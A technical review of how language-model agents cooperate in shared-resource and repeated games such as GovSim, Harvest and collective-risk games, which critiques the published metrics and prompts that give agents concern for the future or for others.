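Hiding the rules also makes a game harder. In the Harvest variant where agents aren't told how apples regrow, every team that Guo and colleagues tested ate the last apple. But these agents have to discover how apples regrow before they can plan around it, so an intervention might work by making them explore more rather than more willing to cooperate.

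### Repeated games without a stock

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs are the same every round, and only the players' memories carry over. A player that defects in round three can cooperate in round four, and if its partner forgives it, both earn the full reward again. In the lake, five fishers who take 20 tons each in the first month cannot repair the damage by cooperating later.

Repeated matrix games can still test patience. With the payoffs used earlier ($R=3$, $T=4$, $P=1$, $S=0$) and a partner that never forgives, cooperating is worth $3/(1-d)$ and defecting is worth $4 + d/(1-d)$, so cooperating is worth at least as much as defecting when $d \geq 1/3$. A prompt about the future could therefore make an agent cooperate by making it care more about retaliation, but not by improving its understanding of a resource, because these games have none. They take little compute and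 are easy to solve, so they are a useful comparison. If an intervention helps in the lake but has no effect in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, that is evidence that it improved foresight about the stock rather than patience in general.

### Games in which the cost comes first

In a collective-risk game, players contribute now to prevent a loss later. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reached 120 units, everyone kept their remaining units. Otherwise, everyone lost them with probability $p$.

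An equal split costs each player 20 units and leaves 20. Paying nothing leaves an expected $40(1-p)$. The group therefore does best to pay nothing when $p$ is below one half and to reach the target exactly when it is above. At a risk of 90%, paying nothing is worth 4 units and the equal split is worth 20. At 10%, paying nothing is worth 36. (Paying nothing is also an equilibrium at every risk below 100%, since one player cannot reach the target alone.)

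This lets the experimenter vary the risk $p$, which the lake does not allow. An agent that weighs future consequences should respond to $p$, and should contribute nothing at $p=0$, where a contribution helps nobody. Huynh and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. All but Grok 4.20 contributed roughly the equal share at every positive risk, and all but GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed at zero risk. People behaved differently in the original experiment, where half of the groups reached the target at a risk of 90% and none did at 10%.

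The standard prompt did not state the agents' goal. When Huynh and colleagues reworded it neutrally and added that only the agent's own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's average contribution at zero risk fell from 20.9 units to 0.3, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 20.0 to 1.4. Yet both contributed about 20 units at 10% risk. Strong risk aversion could explain that, but an experimenter would find it hard to raise their contributions further at 90% risk, where contributing makes sense. Under the new prompt, only GPT-5.6 Luna switched from contributing little at 10% risk (7.7 units) to contributing the equal share at 90% (20.1 units). Qwen3-235B's contributions rose only from 6.4 units to 10.1.

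When Huynh and colleagues asked separately which of two strategies was worth more, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 usually answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk. Under the standard prompt, though, they contributed the same amount whatever the risk. Models may handle a question about consequences differently from a request for a move, so an intervention that improves their answers won't necessarily improve their play.

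An environment can also delay the benefits of cooperation. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* introduces the Phase-Transition Public Goods Game, in which a group must bear costs it cannot recover before it gets any return. Groups of Qwen2.5-7B agents drifted into free-riding and stagnated, while groups of Llama3-8B agents reached the profitable stage. The paper attributes this to Qwen's stronger reasoning and Llama's vaguer altruism, but these two small models differ in too many ways for the comparison to establish the cause. Messages with specific numbers helped the agents cooperate much more than slogans did.

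Like Cleanup, both of these games penalise an agent that has merely become passive, which makes them a good complement to the lake.

### What to look for

The table compares the environments on the features that are fixed by their rules.

| Environment | Where the delay lies | Permanent damage | Best play | Talk between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Apples regrow more slowly | Bare patches | Not known exactly | No |
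| Cleanup | Waste builds up, apples return later | None | Not known exactly | No |
| Common Harvest as text | Apples regrow more slowly | Bare regions | About 410 in total for two agents | No |
| GovSim | Smaller stock next month | Collapse below 5 units | 120 units each, or 130 with a grab in the last month | After each harvest |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Only in the partner's reaction | None | Cooperate throughout, for the pair | Optional |
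| Collective-risk game | Loss after the last round | Loss of all savings | Depends on the risk | No |

For most experiments, a version of GovSim is the best place to start. It has delayed consequences, an irreversible collapse and a known optimum, and agents only have to choose a number. All three scenarios are worth running, since a result from the fishery alone may depend on how easily the model understands fishing. A collective-risk game with several levels of risk can then test whether the same intervention makes agents contribute when contributing is worthwhile.

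How far scores can rise or fall from the baseline depends on the model, so it has to be measured in a pilot with the exact model, prompt and settings of the main experiment. A good baseline group sometimes saves the resource and sometimes loses it, and catches clearly less than it could. If the group always succeeds, adding agents or slowing regrowth will make the game harder, and if it always fails in the first month, removing agents or speeding up regrowth will make it easier. Steering requires a model with downloadable weights, which rules out GPT-5, so its perfect score doesn't matter for steering experiments.

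If agents must catch a minimum amount each month, they can also fail by catching too little, so the game penalises restraint alone. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), groups that started out altruistic sometimes harvested too little and starved, and smaller models often survived longer when they started out selfish. However, the minimum may serve as a hint, as it perhaps did for GPT-5.4 Mini.

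Whether to let agents talk depends on the research question. Piatti and colleagues found that conversation reduced overuse by 21%. When agents can talk, a treated agent can persuade the others as well as change its own catch. A version without conversation isolates the treatment's effect on the agents' own decisions, and running both versions shows how much of a group's improvement depends on what the agents tell each other.

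The prompt should not reveal which month is the last unless the experiment is about the effect of knowing it. Huynh and colleagues told their agents that there were ten rounds, and groups of Qwen3-235B agents usually contributed 2 units each for nine rounds and then almost nothing in the tenth. They missed the target in nearly every game, although contributing 2 units each again in the tenth round would have reached it. An agent made more attentive to the future might notice such an ending sooner, and an experimenter who saw only the missed target would conclude that the intervention had made the agent short-sighted.

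## Measuring cooperation over a long horizon

Suppose three groups of five fishers play the standard lake game for twelve months. In the first group, every fisher takes 20 tons in the first month, which empties the lake. In the second, every fisher takes 2 tons a month, so 90 tons remain and the stock always returns to its limit of 100. In the third, every fisher takes 10 tons a month. The table shows their scores on the measures that Piatti and colleagues introduced with GovSim, assuming that every run goes the same way. Over-usage has two rows because its published formula has a problem, explained below.

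| Measure | 20 tons each | 2 tons each | 10 tons each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival time, in months | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Survival rate | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Total catch of the group, in tons | 100 | 120 | 600 |
| Efficiency | 16.7% | 20% | 100% |
| Equality | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Over-usage, against the whole group's limit | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Over-usage, against an equal share of that limit | 100% | 0% | 0% |

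The 2-ton group always survives, but in a whole year it lands only 20 tons more than the 20-ton group lands in a month. Survival alone therefore cannot show that an intervention has made agents cooperate successfully, because an intervention that only made them timid would also look like a complete success. Timidity is a particular risk with strong steering.

### Survival time and survival rate

Survival time is

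$$m = \max\{t : h(t) > C\},$$

where $h(t)$ is the stock at the start of month $t$ and $C$ is the collapse level of 5 tons. The survival rate is the share of runs with $m = 12$.

Since $h(t)$ is the stock before the month's catch, a group that empties the lake in month 12 still gets the maximum survival time. That is reasonable if the agents know that the game is ending, but it can also hide a collapse in progress. Suppose that five fishers take 10 tons each for nine months and then start asking for 12 tons each. The stock begins the last three months at 100, 80 and 40 tons, and the lake is empty at the end. The group has a survival time of 12 months and a total catch of 610 tons, but it would have nothing to catch in month 13. Reporting the stock left after the last catch would show the collapse.

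Twelve rounds can also be too few. The energy game of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues lasted 24 rounds, and its scarcest main condition set demand 20% above the fastest possible regrowth. Among the runs that emptied the reserve, it first ran out in round 14.3 on average for Grok-4.3, round 17.0 for Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and round 19.8 for GPT-5.4-mini. The second half of the game accounted for at least 93% of the electricity that agents had to buy from outside. An experiment that stopped after round 12 would have missed nearly all of the harm. There was an earlier warning, though, because the agents' requests over the first twelve rounds averaged between 1.04 and 1.48 times the fastest possible regrowth, depending on the model.

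### Total gain and efficiency

An agent's total gain is the sum of its catches, $R_i = \sum_t r_{i,t}$. Papers aggregate this gain across agents differently. Piatti and colleagues report the average per agent, so their 66 units for GPT-4o corresponds to 330 for the group of five. Faulkner and colleagues report the group's total, which they call "social welfare".

Efficiency compares the group's total with a ceiling:

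$$u = 1 - \frac{\max\left(0,\; T f(0) - \sum_i R_i\right)}{T f(0)}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of months and $f(0)$ is the sustainability threshold at the start, so the ceiling for the lake is $12 \times 50 = 600$ tons.

Efficiency can distinguish between groups that survive equally long. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per model. The GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o groups lasted twelve months in every run, with no over-usage. But the GPT-4-turbo agents caught the full 120 tons each, while the GPT-4o agents caught 71.3 tons each, an efficiency of 59.4%.

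The ceiling of 600 tons is below the true maximum of 650, which includes taking everything in the last month. The formula counts any total above 600 as 100%, so a group that empties the lake in the last month scores the same as one that leaves 50 tons. This hides the difference that an experiment on how agents respond to a known last month would need to measure. Dividing by 650 instead gives the steady 10-ton group a score of 92.3%.

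The ceiling also assumes that the lake starts full. If the lake starts at 60 tons, $f(0)$ is 30 and the ceiling is 360 tons. A group that takes 30 tons every month reaches that ceiling and scores 100%, but a group that took 10 tons in the first month would refill the lake and could then take 50 tons a month, for a total of 560 tons.

### Equality

GovSim's equality measure is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

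$$e = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2n \sum_i R_i},$$

where $n$ is the number of agents. If one fisher takes 60 tons and the other four take 10 each, $e$ is 60%. If one fisher takes everything, it is 20% rather than zero, since the lowest possible value is $1/n$. This makes scores from groups of different sizes hard to compare. (The names can also confuse. Shen and colleagues list this measure as "inequality", and Faulkner and colleagues call their equality score a Gini index, but in both papers a higher number means a more equal group.)

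All three example groups score 100% on equality, so equality doesn't measure how much a group catches or whether its lake survives. A more equal group can even catch less. In the 20-agent experiments of Faulkner and colleagues, two types of GPT-4.1 group survived all six cycles in every run. Groups that elected leaders from a mostly self-interested set of candidates caught 207 tons on average, with an equality of 0.80, while groups with a permanent prosocial leader caught 173 tons, with an equality of 0.95.

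### Over-usage

Over-usage is supposed to be the share of catches that exceed the sustainability threshold. Piatti and colleagues print it as

$$o = \frac{\sum_i \sum_t \mathbb{1}[r_{i,t} > f(t)]}{n\,m},$$

where the numerator counts the catches above $f(t)$. But $f(t)$ is the limit for the whole group, 50 tons when the lake is full, and the formula compares it with the catch of a single agent. Five fishers who destroy the lake by taking 20 tons each therefore have an over-usage of zero. Shen and colleagues reprint the formula with the same flaw.

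The published results must come from a different calculation. Only one fisher a month can take more than half of the stock, so a group of five could never score above 20% on the printed formula, but the original results go up to 47%. The reproduction by Curvo and colleagues suggests that the calculation used a limit for each agent. In their default runs with GPT-4o-mini, every agent caught exactly 20 tons and over-usage was 100%, so the limit must have been below 20 tons. The natural candidate is $50/5 = 10$ tons.

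Dividing by the number of agents does not explain the original results. Groups of Llama-3-70B agents emptied the resource in the first month with an average equality of 90.7% and an over-usage of 38.7%, which under this definition would be about two in five agents. But if only two of five agents take more than 10 units each while the group empties a stock of 100, equality cannot exceed 70%. The original code may have counted requests instead of catches. Until someone settles this, over-usage figures from different papers are not comparable.

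By similar arithmetic, a lake that fails in its first month can yield at most 20 tons per agent, but Curvo and colleagues report an average of 30 for Llama-2-7B groups with a survival time of one month. Checking a results table against the rules of the game takes a few minutes and is worth doing before relying on the table.

The threshold itself also varies. Faulkner and colleagues define it as the largest equal catch per agent that lets the stock refill to capacity, or comes as close as possible:

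$$\psi = \max\left(\frac{S\rho - M}{k\rho},\, 0\right),$$

where $S$ is the stock, $\rho$ the growth factor, $M$ the capacity and $k$ the number of agents. For five fishers and a full lake that doubles, this gives 10 tons, the same as an equal share of GovSim's limit. At 60 tons, it gives 2 tons each instead of 6, because GovSim requires only that the stock does not shrink. At 50 tons or less, it gives zero, so any catch counts as excessive.

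Even with a correct threshold, over-usage scores a catch of 11 tons the same as one of 60, and it gives the 2-ton and 10-ton groups the same perfect score. Dividing the group's monthly catch by $f(t)$ avoids both problems. This ratio is 2.0 for the 20-ton group, 1.0 for the 10-ton group and 0.2 for the 2-ton group.

Combining the measures into one score doesn't help. Shen and colleagues use a weighted average in which survival time, survival rate and the absence of over-usage count for a quarter each, and gain and equality for an eighth each. The three example groups score 16.7, 90 and 100 points if over-usage is measured against an equal share of the limit and the maximum gain per agent is 120 tons. The 2-ton group scores 90 even though it catches only a fifth as much fish as the group that scores 100.

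### Comparing a group with a calculated path

The lake is simple enough that its best total can be worked out by hand. For their energy reserve, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had to compute benchmarks numerically. Agent $i$'s payoff over the whole game is

$$U_i = \sum_t d^t u_{i,t},$$

where $d$ is the discount factor and $u_{i,t}$ is the agent's payoff in round $t$. That payoff is negative. Each unit of electricity bought from outside costs 1, and each unit of demand that the agent switches off costs 0.5. A full reserve has no value in itself, only through the electricity it supplies later.

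In the social-planner benchmark, a single decision-maker chooses one policy for all four agents to maximise the sum of their payoffs. In the open-access benchmark, each agent chooses the policy that maximises its own payoff, given what the others do. If the planner can preserve the reserve, depletion was avoidable. If open access also preserves it, self-interest alone does not explain the depletion.

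To compare real groups with these paths, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues define the reserve gap:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\max(0,\; S^*_t - S_t)}{S^*_t}.$$

$S_t$ is the reserve at the end of round $t$, and $S^*_t$ is half the reserve's capacity, the level at which it regrows fastest. The gap is 0 if the reserve never ends a round below that level and 1 if it is always empty. In the scarcest main condition ($d = 0.95$), both benchmarks had a gap of 0, while the average gap was 0.394 for GPT-5.4-mini groups, 0.455 for Gemini-3.1-flash-lite groups and 0.576 for Grok-4.3 groups.

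A group that hardly used the reserve would also have a gap of zero. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore also report totals over all rounds for the electricity bought from outside, the capacity lost, and the reserve's shortfall below a deep-discharge floor (a level below which the storage can lose capacity). They keep these figures separate because they consider any weights for combining them arbitrary.

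The benchmarks depend on simplifying assumptions. They allow only policies with fixed fractions, such as always requesting 80% of what the agent needs, and the open-access solution is an approximate equilibrium. They also treat the game as endless, but the agents played 24 rounds without knowing when it would end.

The equivalent benchmarks for the lake are 650 tons for a planner and 100 tons for selfish fishers who know which month is the last. The 2-ton group's total of 120 tons is 3.6% of the way from the selfish benchmark to the planner's, and the 10-ton group's 600 tons is 91% of the way.

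### Behaviour that averages hide

In repeated games without a stock, the usual measure is the cooperation rate, the share of choices that are cooperative. An agent that cooperates at random half of the time has a rate of 50%. So does one that always cooperates with fair partners and never with exploitative ones, if it meets both equally often.

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, separate such cases in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Their agents played 30-round games against programmed opponents that were either generous, meaning that they tried to sustain mutual cooperation, or extortionate, meaning that they took advantage of cooperators. With $p$ as the cooperation rate in a given situation, two of their measures are

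$$\Delta = p(\text{generous}) - p(\text{extortionate}), \qquad \rho_{\text{drop}} = p(CC) - p(CD).$$

$CC$ means both players cooperated in the previous round, and $CD$ means the agent cooperated but its opponent defected. An agent that discriminates between opponents has a high $\Delta$, and one that stops cooperating after a betrayal has a high $\rho_{\text{drop}}$.

The average $\Delta$ was 0.29 for three small reasoning models, which write out long deliberations before answering, and -0.03 for two ordinary instruction-tuned models. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the instruction-tuned models, cooperated more often after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation, with a $\rho_{\text{drop}}$ of -0.28. A high cooperation rate from such a model would indicate passivity.

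Jung and colleagues also tested a prompt with a reminder that maximising the immediate payoff may not produce the highest total score. The prompt raised Qwen3-8B's $\Delta$ from 0.53 to 0.80. The model cooperated more steadily with generous opponents, but its cooperation with extortionate ones still collapsed. An average over all opponents would have hidden this difference. The instruction-tuned model they tested showed no improvement.

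Another measure is the round in which an agent first defects. If the agent never defects, the value is set to one more than the number of rounds. Among people, cooperation often ends at the first defection. Language model agents sometimes defect and then return to cooperating, so an early first defection may not mean that cooperation has ended.

In the lake scenario, a first defection corresponds to the first month in which the group's catch exceeds the threshold, and $\rho_{\text{drop}}$ corresponds to the change in an agent's catch, as a share of the stock, after another agent has overfished.

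### Why agents' words are weak evidence

Cooperative language is easy to count, but it may not match what agents do. Jung and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models used about three cooperative words for every word related to defection, compared with 1.3 for reasoning models. Yet in one-round games with no information about the opponent's reputation, the instruction-tuned models cooperated 20% of the time and the reasoning models 60%. This evidence of a mismatch is only suggestive, because the words and the choices come from different tasks.

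Classifying whole statements brings its own errors. Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo sort the fishers' remarks into eight categories, such as persuasion and seeking consensus. One of the researchers labelled 100 remarks by hand and agreed with the model's label on 72 of them.

Agents can also agree on a bad decision. Shen and colleagues had teams of three models debate multiple-choice questions, and told them how strongly to follow each other's opinions. In one experiment, switching from wholly negative to wholly positive influence raised the share of initial disagreements that ended in consensus from 33.8% to 76.9%, but the share of those consensuses that were correct fell from 66.9% to 58.4%. Fishers can similarly agree on too large a catch, such as the 12 tons each that empties the lake in the third month. Conversation can help explain a result, but researchers have to use the catches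 to establish it. This is especially important for steered models, because their wording may change more than their choices.

### A minimum set to report

A study of a shared resource should report at least the following, with one value per run before any averaging:

- The group's total catch, next to the best possible total and the total from stripping the resource at once (650 and 100 tons for the lake).
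- Survival time and the stock left after the last catch.
- The group's catch in each month divided by the sustainability threshold, with the formula for the threshold.
- Equality, with the number of agents.

For a repeated game without a shared stock, the equivalent measures are the total payoff and the cooperation rate, with the rate split by what the partner did in the previous round. Publishing each agent's monthly request and catch takes little effort and lets readers recompute all of these measures, including over-usage under whichever definition they prefer.

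## Prompts that give the agent a concern for the future

The trait prompt in *Navigating Social Dilemmas with LLM-based Agents via Consideration of Future Consequences* comes from the Consideration of Future Consequences scale, which Strathman and colleagues published in 1994. The scale measures how much people think about the distant outcomes of their present behaviour and let those outcomes influence their decisions.

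### What the scale measures in people

People rate 12 statements from 1 (extremely uncharacteristic of them) to 5 (extremely characteristic). The five statements about distant outcomes include one about giving up happiness now for a later result, and the seven about immediate outcomes include one about ignoring warnings because problems will sort themselves out. *Waiting for it*, a study of anorexia risk and delayed rewards, describes the usual scoring, which reverses the ratings on the seven immediate statements and adds up all 12 for a total between 12 and 60.

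Adding up scores on the immediate and future statements treats concern for the future as the opposite of concern for the present, and later research casts doubt on that. *Time Perspective and Sustainable Behavior* (Arnocky, Milfont and Nicol, 2014) cites a study in which the two sets of scores correlated at only -0.29. In the same study, how steeply people discounted later rewards was related to their scores on the immediate statements but not significantly to their scores on the future ones.

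Arnocky and colleagues found a similar split in a survey of 78 students. Students who scored low on the immediate statements cared more about the environment and were more motivated to protect it, even after controlling for their values. Scores on the future statements had no significant effect. In a second study, a task that subtly brought the future to mind raised people's environmental concern. A drop in concern with immediate outcomes explained part of the rise, but a change in concern with future outcomes did not.

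The long-term prompt contains only the five future statements, the part of the scale that predicted less in these studies. If language models resemble people in this respect, a prompt that denies the seven immediate statements ("You do not ignore warnings about future problems") might work better, and this would be easy to test. The analogy is limited because Arnocky and colleagues measured attitudes and intentions, and nobody in their studies had to share a resource.

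### Building the prompt

At every step, the agent receives the rules, what it can see, its latest reward and its five most recent experiences. The instructions that distinguish the conditions come in four parts:

1. The motivation, which is to earn as much reward as possible.
2. A "basic rationale", meant to prevent invalid moves, help the model use a long text, and discourage uncoordinated actions that could damage the environment irreversibly.
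3. The trait, meaning either the long-term or the short-term statements.
4. An unfinished sentence for the model to complete: "Based on my trait and motivation, my decision is".

Nguyen and colleagues write the first three parts as

$$\Psi = \Psi_m \oplus \Psi_r \oplus \Psi_{\text{CFC}},$$

where $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. The self-interest baseline has the motivation and the rationale but no trait. In the apple game, the model makes each decision in a single call, so the trait has to influence the choice without a chain of separate reasoning steps.

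Nguyen and colleagues leave two details of the prompt unclear for anyone repeating the experiment. Their formula puts the trait after the rationale, but they also write that the rationale came right before the question in all experiments. More seriously, they describe the purposes of the rationale but don't print its text, and a warning about irreversible damage could itself be a hint to save the apples.

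### Results with two agents

The main test used the two-player version of Common Harvest. Nguyen and colleagues ran each condition 20 times with Llama-3.1-70B and with Qwen-2.5-72B. Long-term agents made the apples last longer than the baseline agents did and earned more in total. They waited or went to check the other region when apples were running low. Short-term agents were even greedier than the baseline agents.

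The charts show significance levels from two-sided Mann-Whitney tests, which rank the runs from two conditions together and check whether one condition tends to rank higher. Most of the marked differences reached $p \le 0.0001$. With 20 runs per condition and no ties, that requires the run from the better condition to have the better result in at least about 86% of all possible pairs, so these effects were large relative to the variation between runs.

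The short-term condition also shows that extra text alone cannot have produced the restraint. Both trait prompts add a list of statements under the same heading, yet they changed behaviour in opposite directions. However, the two lists are not exact opposites, because the short-term prompt describes a person who is careless as well as impatient. A long-term agent "considers" the future and is "willing" to make sacrifices, while a short-term agent "only" acts on immediate concerns and generally ignores warnings.

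Even if a prompt raises both survival and reward, it may only have made the agents pick less often. Suppose each agent stays in its own region and flips a coin at every step, picking an apple on heads and waiting on tails, however many apples are left. Under the game's rules, two such agents earn about 200 on average without any foresight or patience, compared with about 115 for two agents that pick at every step. Their games also last longer, and about four in five run the full 50 steps.

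A far-sighted agent should pick from a full region and wait when only two apples are left, while an agent that decides at random would pick equally often in both cases. Nguyen and colleagues report that long-term agents held back when apples were running out, which suggests foresight, but they give no picking rates. A table of how often agents picked at each number of remaining apples would settle whether they were looking ahead, and the game logs contain the data.

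### The trait and the rationale together

Nguyen and colleagues also ran the agents without the basic rationale. The table shows how much the rationale added to each average. An apple is worth 5 points of reward.

| Model | Prompt | Change in common reward | Change in depletion time, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Baseline | +8.0 | +6.85 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Short-term | +4.25 | +0.5 |
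| Llama-3.1-70B | Long-term | +30.75 | +0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Baseline | -1.0 | +3.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Short-term | -0.25 | -0.05 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Long-term | +43.75 | +10.0 |

Without the rationale, the long-term agents earned 30.75 fewer points with Llama and 43.75 fewer with Qwen, or about six and nine apples. The baseline agents' rewards changed much less, so the trait's advantage over the baseline was 22.75 points larger with the rationale for Llama and 44.75 points larger for Qwen. Part of the benefit that the main experiment attributes to the trait therefore depends on the rationale.

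The rationale extended survival by ten steps for Qwen's long-term agents but by almost none for Llama's, although it added nearly seven for Llama's baseline agents. Without the rationale, Llama's long-term agents thus made the apples last about as long but harvested fewer of them. They may have been too cautious, or they may have wasted turns on invalid moves, which the rationale was supposed to prevent.

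If the rationale alone delays depletion by almost seven steps in the Llama baseline, it already contains some of the treatment. The main comparison is still fair because every condition includes the rationale, but it measures what the trait adds to an agent that has already had some guidance. Isolating the effect of the trait requires testing all four combinations of trait and rationale, and reporting the averages and their uncertainty as well as the differences.

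### Five agents that talk

The second experiment tested whether the effect holds for agents that do more than name an action. Nguyen and colleagues ran Llama-3-70B agents in three five-player scenarios modelled on GovSim (fish, pasture and pollution). Before deciding, each agent called the model several times to store key events, retrieve relevant memories, reason about them and talk to the others. The researchers compared groups with the long-term prompt, groups with a steering vector and self-interested groups, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

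Groups with the long-term prompt harvested more and lasted longer than self-interested groups in all three scenarios. Llama-3-70B was a suitable model because its groups had emptied the resource in the first month in Piatti and colleagues' experiments, which left much room for improvement. All five agents in a group ran on the same model. Shen and colleagues make the same choice in their GovSim experiments because a mixture of stronger and weaker models could create leaders and followers regardless of the prompt.

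Agents with the long-term prompt also used words such as "sustainability" more often in conversation. This may be part of how the prompt works, since such talk could persuade other agents to take less. The agents may also just be echoing the prompt, or they may talk about sustainability more because their group has survived, since a group that still has fish has more reason to discuss how to keep them.

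### What the wording leaves open

None of the five long-term statements mentions other people, the apples or how they regrow, so the prompt reveals the desired behavior less than an instruction to harvest sustainably would. But the full text of the prompt shows that several of the statements could reduce harvesting without making the agent more patient.

| What the agent learns about itself | What this could change |
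|---|---|
| It considers how things might be and tries to influence them | Foresight |
| It often acts for outcomes that may be many years away | Patience, but over a period far longer than the game |
| It is willing to sacrifice immediate happiness or well-being | Patience, mere restraint or altruism |
| It takes warnings about distant harm seriously | Caution, or attention to the rule that empty regions stay empty |
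| It puts important distant consequences above less important immediate ones | Patience |

The statement about sacrifice is the most troublesome. In the questionnaire, it refers to a person's own future, but the prompt's phrase "future outcomes" could refer to anyone's. A model may also associate a willingness to make sacrifices with generosity, since the two often go together in descriptions of people. Running the prompt without this statement, and then with this statement alone, would show how much it contributes.

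The time spans do not fit the game either. Two of the long-term statements refer to "many years", but the game ends after 50 steps. One of the short-term statements defines immediate outcomes as "a matter of days or weeks". If a step is a day, the whole game takes about seven weeks, so an agent that follows this statement literally should care about every apple in the game. The agents became greedier instead. They probably treated the statements as a description of a character to imitate, rather than as instructions about how much to value outcomes at particular delays. A character who cares about the future may also have other qualities, such as thrift or an interest in conservation.

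The unfinished sentence at the end of the prompt may also have differed between agents. The diagram of the baseline agent shows "Based on my motivation, my decision is", while those of the trait and steered agents show "trait and motivation". Yet Nguyen and colleagues write that the baseline and steered agents received the same prompt, so the diagrams may not match what they ran. If the difference was real, the word "trait" directed the treated agents back to the statements just before they answered. This would not affect the comparison between long-term and short-term agents, which shared the ending, but it could inflate the gap between long-term agents and the baseline. Giving the baseline agent the same ending and an irrelevant trait, such as a liking for tidy desks, would remove the problem.

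### Prompts about other people's rewards

Prompts based on social value orientation (SVO) offer a useful comparison, because they concern other people rather than time. SVO measures how much weight a person gives to other people's outcomes relative to their own. Psychologists express it as an angle, with the person's own reward on the horizontal axis and the others' average reward on the vertical one. In the standard test, a person divides points with a stranger six times, and the angle is

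$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar{c}_{\text{other}} - 50}{\bar{c}_{\text{self}} - 50}\right),$$

where $\bar{c}_{\text{self}}$ and $\bar{c}_{\text{other}}$ are the average amounts that go to each side. Angles between about 22° and 57° count as cooperative, larger ones as altruistic, those from -12° to 22° as individualistic, and anything lower as competitive.

The angle can also be translated into the lake model. Suppose a fisher weights its own catch by $\cos\theta$ and the average catch of the other four by $\sin\theta$. A ton caught by one of the others then counts as $\tan\theta/4$ tons of its own, and the discount factor it needs to cooperate falls from 5/6 to

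$$d \ge \frac{5}{6+\tan\theta}.$$

At 45°, in the middle of the cooperative range, the threshold is 5/7, or about 0.71. An SVO prompt could therefore make a moderately patient agent save the lake without changing its patience.

Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, tested SVO prompts on eight models in the Centipede Game. Two players take turns choosing to pass or to stop the game, and the one who stops takes three quarters of a pot and leaves the rest to the other. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 with every pass, for up to six decisions. The first player gets 30 points by stopping at once. If it passes, it gets 20 when the other player stops next, but it can take 90 when the other passes too. Selfish players who reason backward from the end stop immediately.

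The prompt listed the six divisions a real participant had chosen, gave the resulting angle and its label, and told the model to act accordingly. Higher angles generally made the models less likely to stop, except at the last decision in a version where passing left both players with nothing. A prompt about other people's rewards thus led agents to give up an immediate gain for a larger later one, which is also the result a prompt about the future is meant to produce. If agents wait longer, an experimenter cannot tell from that alone which concern the prompt has strengthened.

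Changes of this kind do not require a good understanding of the game. GPT-5.4 Mini passed the comprehension test less than 23% of the time, but with SVO prompts it came closer than any other model to human play in the version that ends with an equal split. Saponara and colleagues conclude that the important ability is matching a described preference to a suitable action. The same may be true of the long-term prompt, so researchers should check separately whether their agents can predict how the resource will change.

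Giving the agent the questionnaire afterwards is not a reliable check either. When Saponara and colleagues gave the models the SVO test without a profile, the answers changed with the wording and the order of the options, and the answers did not explain how the models played. An agent with the long-term prompt would probably score high on the consideration scale simply because its prompt contains five of the scale's 12 statements.

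SVO prompts do not always work as intended. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), agents read an explanation of SVO and their own SVO angle, then played Port of Mars, a game in which a group has to maintain a shared habitat to survive. Selfish agents were far more likely than prosocial ones to ask for more than they offered in trades. But the paper suggests that the models may have a built-in prosocial tendency that the prompt cannot fully override. A prompt that gives agents a short-term trait could fail to take full effect for the same reason.

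### Reminders and stated goals

Other researchers have prompted the agent to consider later rounds without giving it a personality. Jung and colleagues wrote their one-sentence reminder about the total score after reading the reasoning of Qwen3-8B, which often treated each round of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma as the only one. If the opponent cooperates with probability $p$, the expected payoff in that round is $3p$ for cooperating and $5p + (1-p) = 4p+1$ for defecting. Defecting earns more for every value of $p$, so the model defected.

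The reminder corrects a specific mistake, whereas the trait prompt leaves the agent to work out what concern for the future implies. The reminder is therefore easier to interpret, but it also comes closer to giving away the answer. It helped Qwen3-8B tell generous opponents from exploitative ones. In groups of five agents that played each other in pairs, it also made cooperation more stable and delayed the first defection.

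The reported failure with an instruction-tuned model is less clear. Jung and colleagues compare the treated model with the average of two untreated ones, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. After a betrayal, cooperation fell by 0.18 in the treated model and by an average of 0.07 in the untreated ones, so the reminder looks harmful. But their description of the method suggests that the treated model was Llama. If so, the right comparison is with untreated Llama, where cooperation fell by 0.28, and the reminder may have helped slightly.

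Experimenters can also state the time horizon in the agent's goal. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) compares a short-sighted prompt with one that tells agents to maximise their total over several rounds of a market game, in which firms choose how much to produce. Agents with the longer goal recognised that the game was repeated, but they changed their output very slowly, and their final output depended on their random first move. When the prompt gave no horizon, agents seemed to switch at random between short-term and long-term play, and how much they did so varied by model. A baseline prompt without a stated horizon could therefore produce noisy results and make models hard to compare.

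Giving agents a long-term goal does not guarantee cooperation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, told all their agents to aim for long-term cumulative reward, but cooperation still declined in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game when the agents could see more of the past. Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-augmented Empirical Game Theoretic Simulation for Social-Ecological Systems*, found that system prompts were less effective at changing behaviour than payoffs set with the help of experts.

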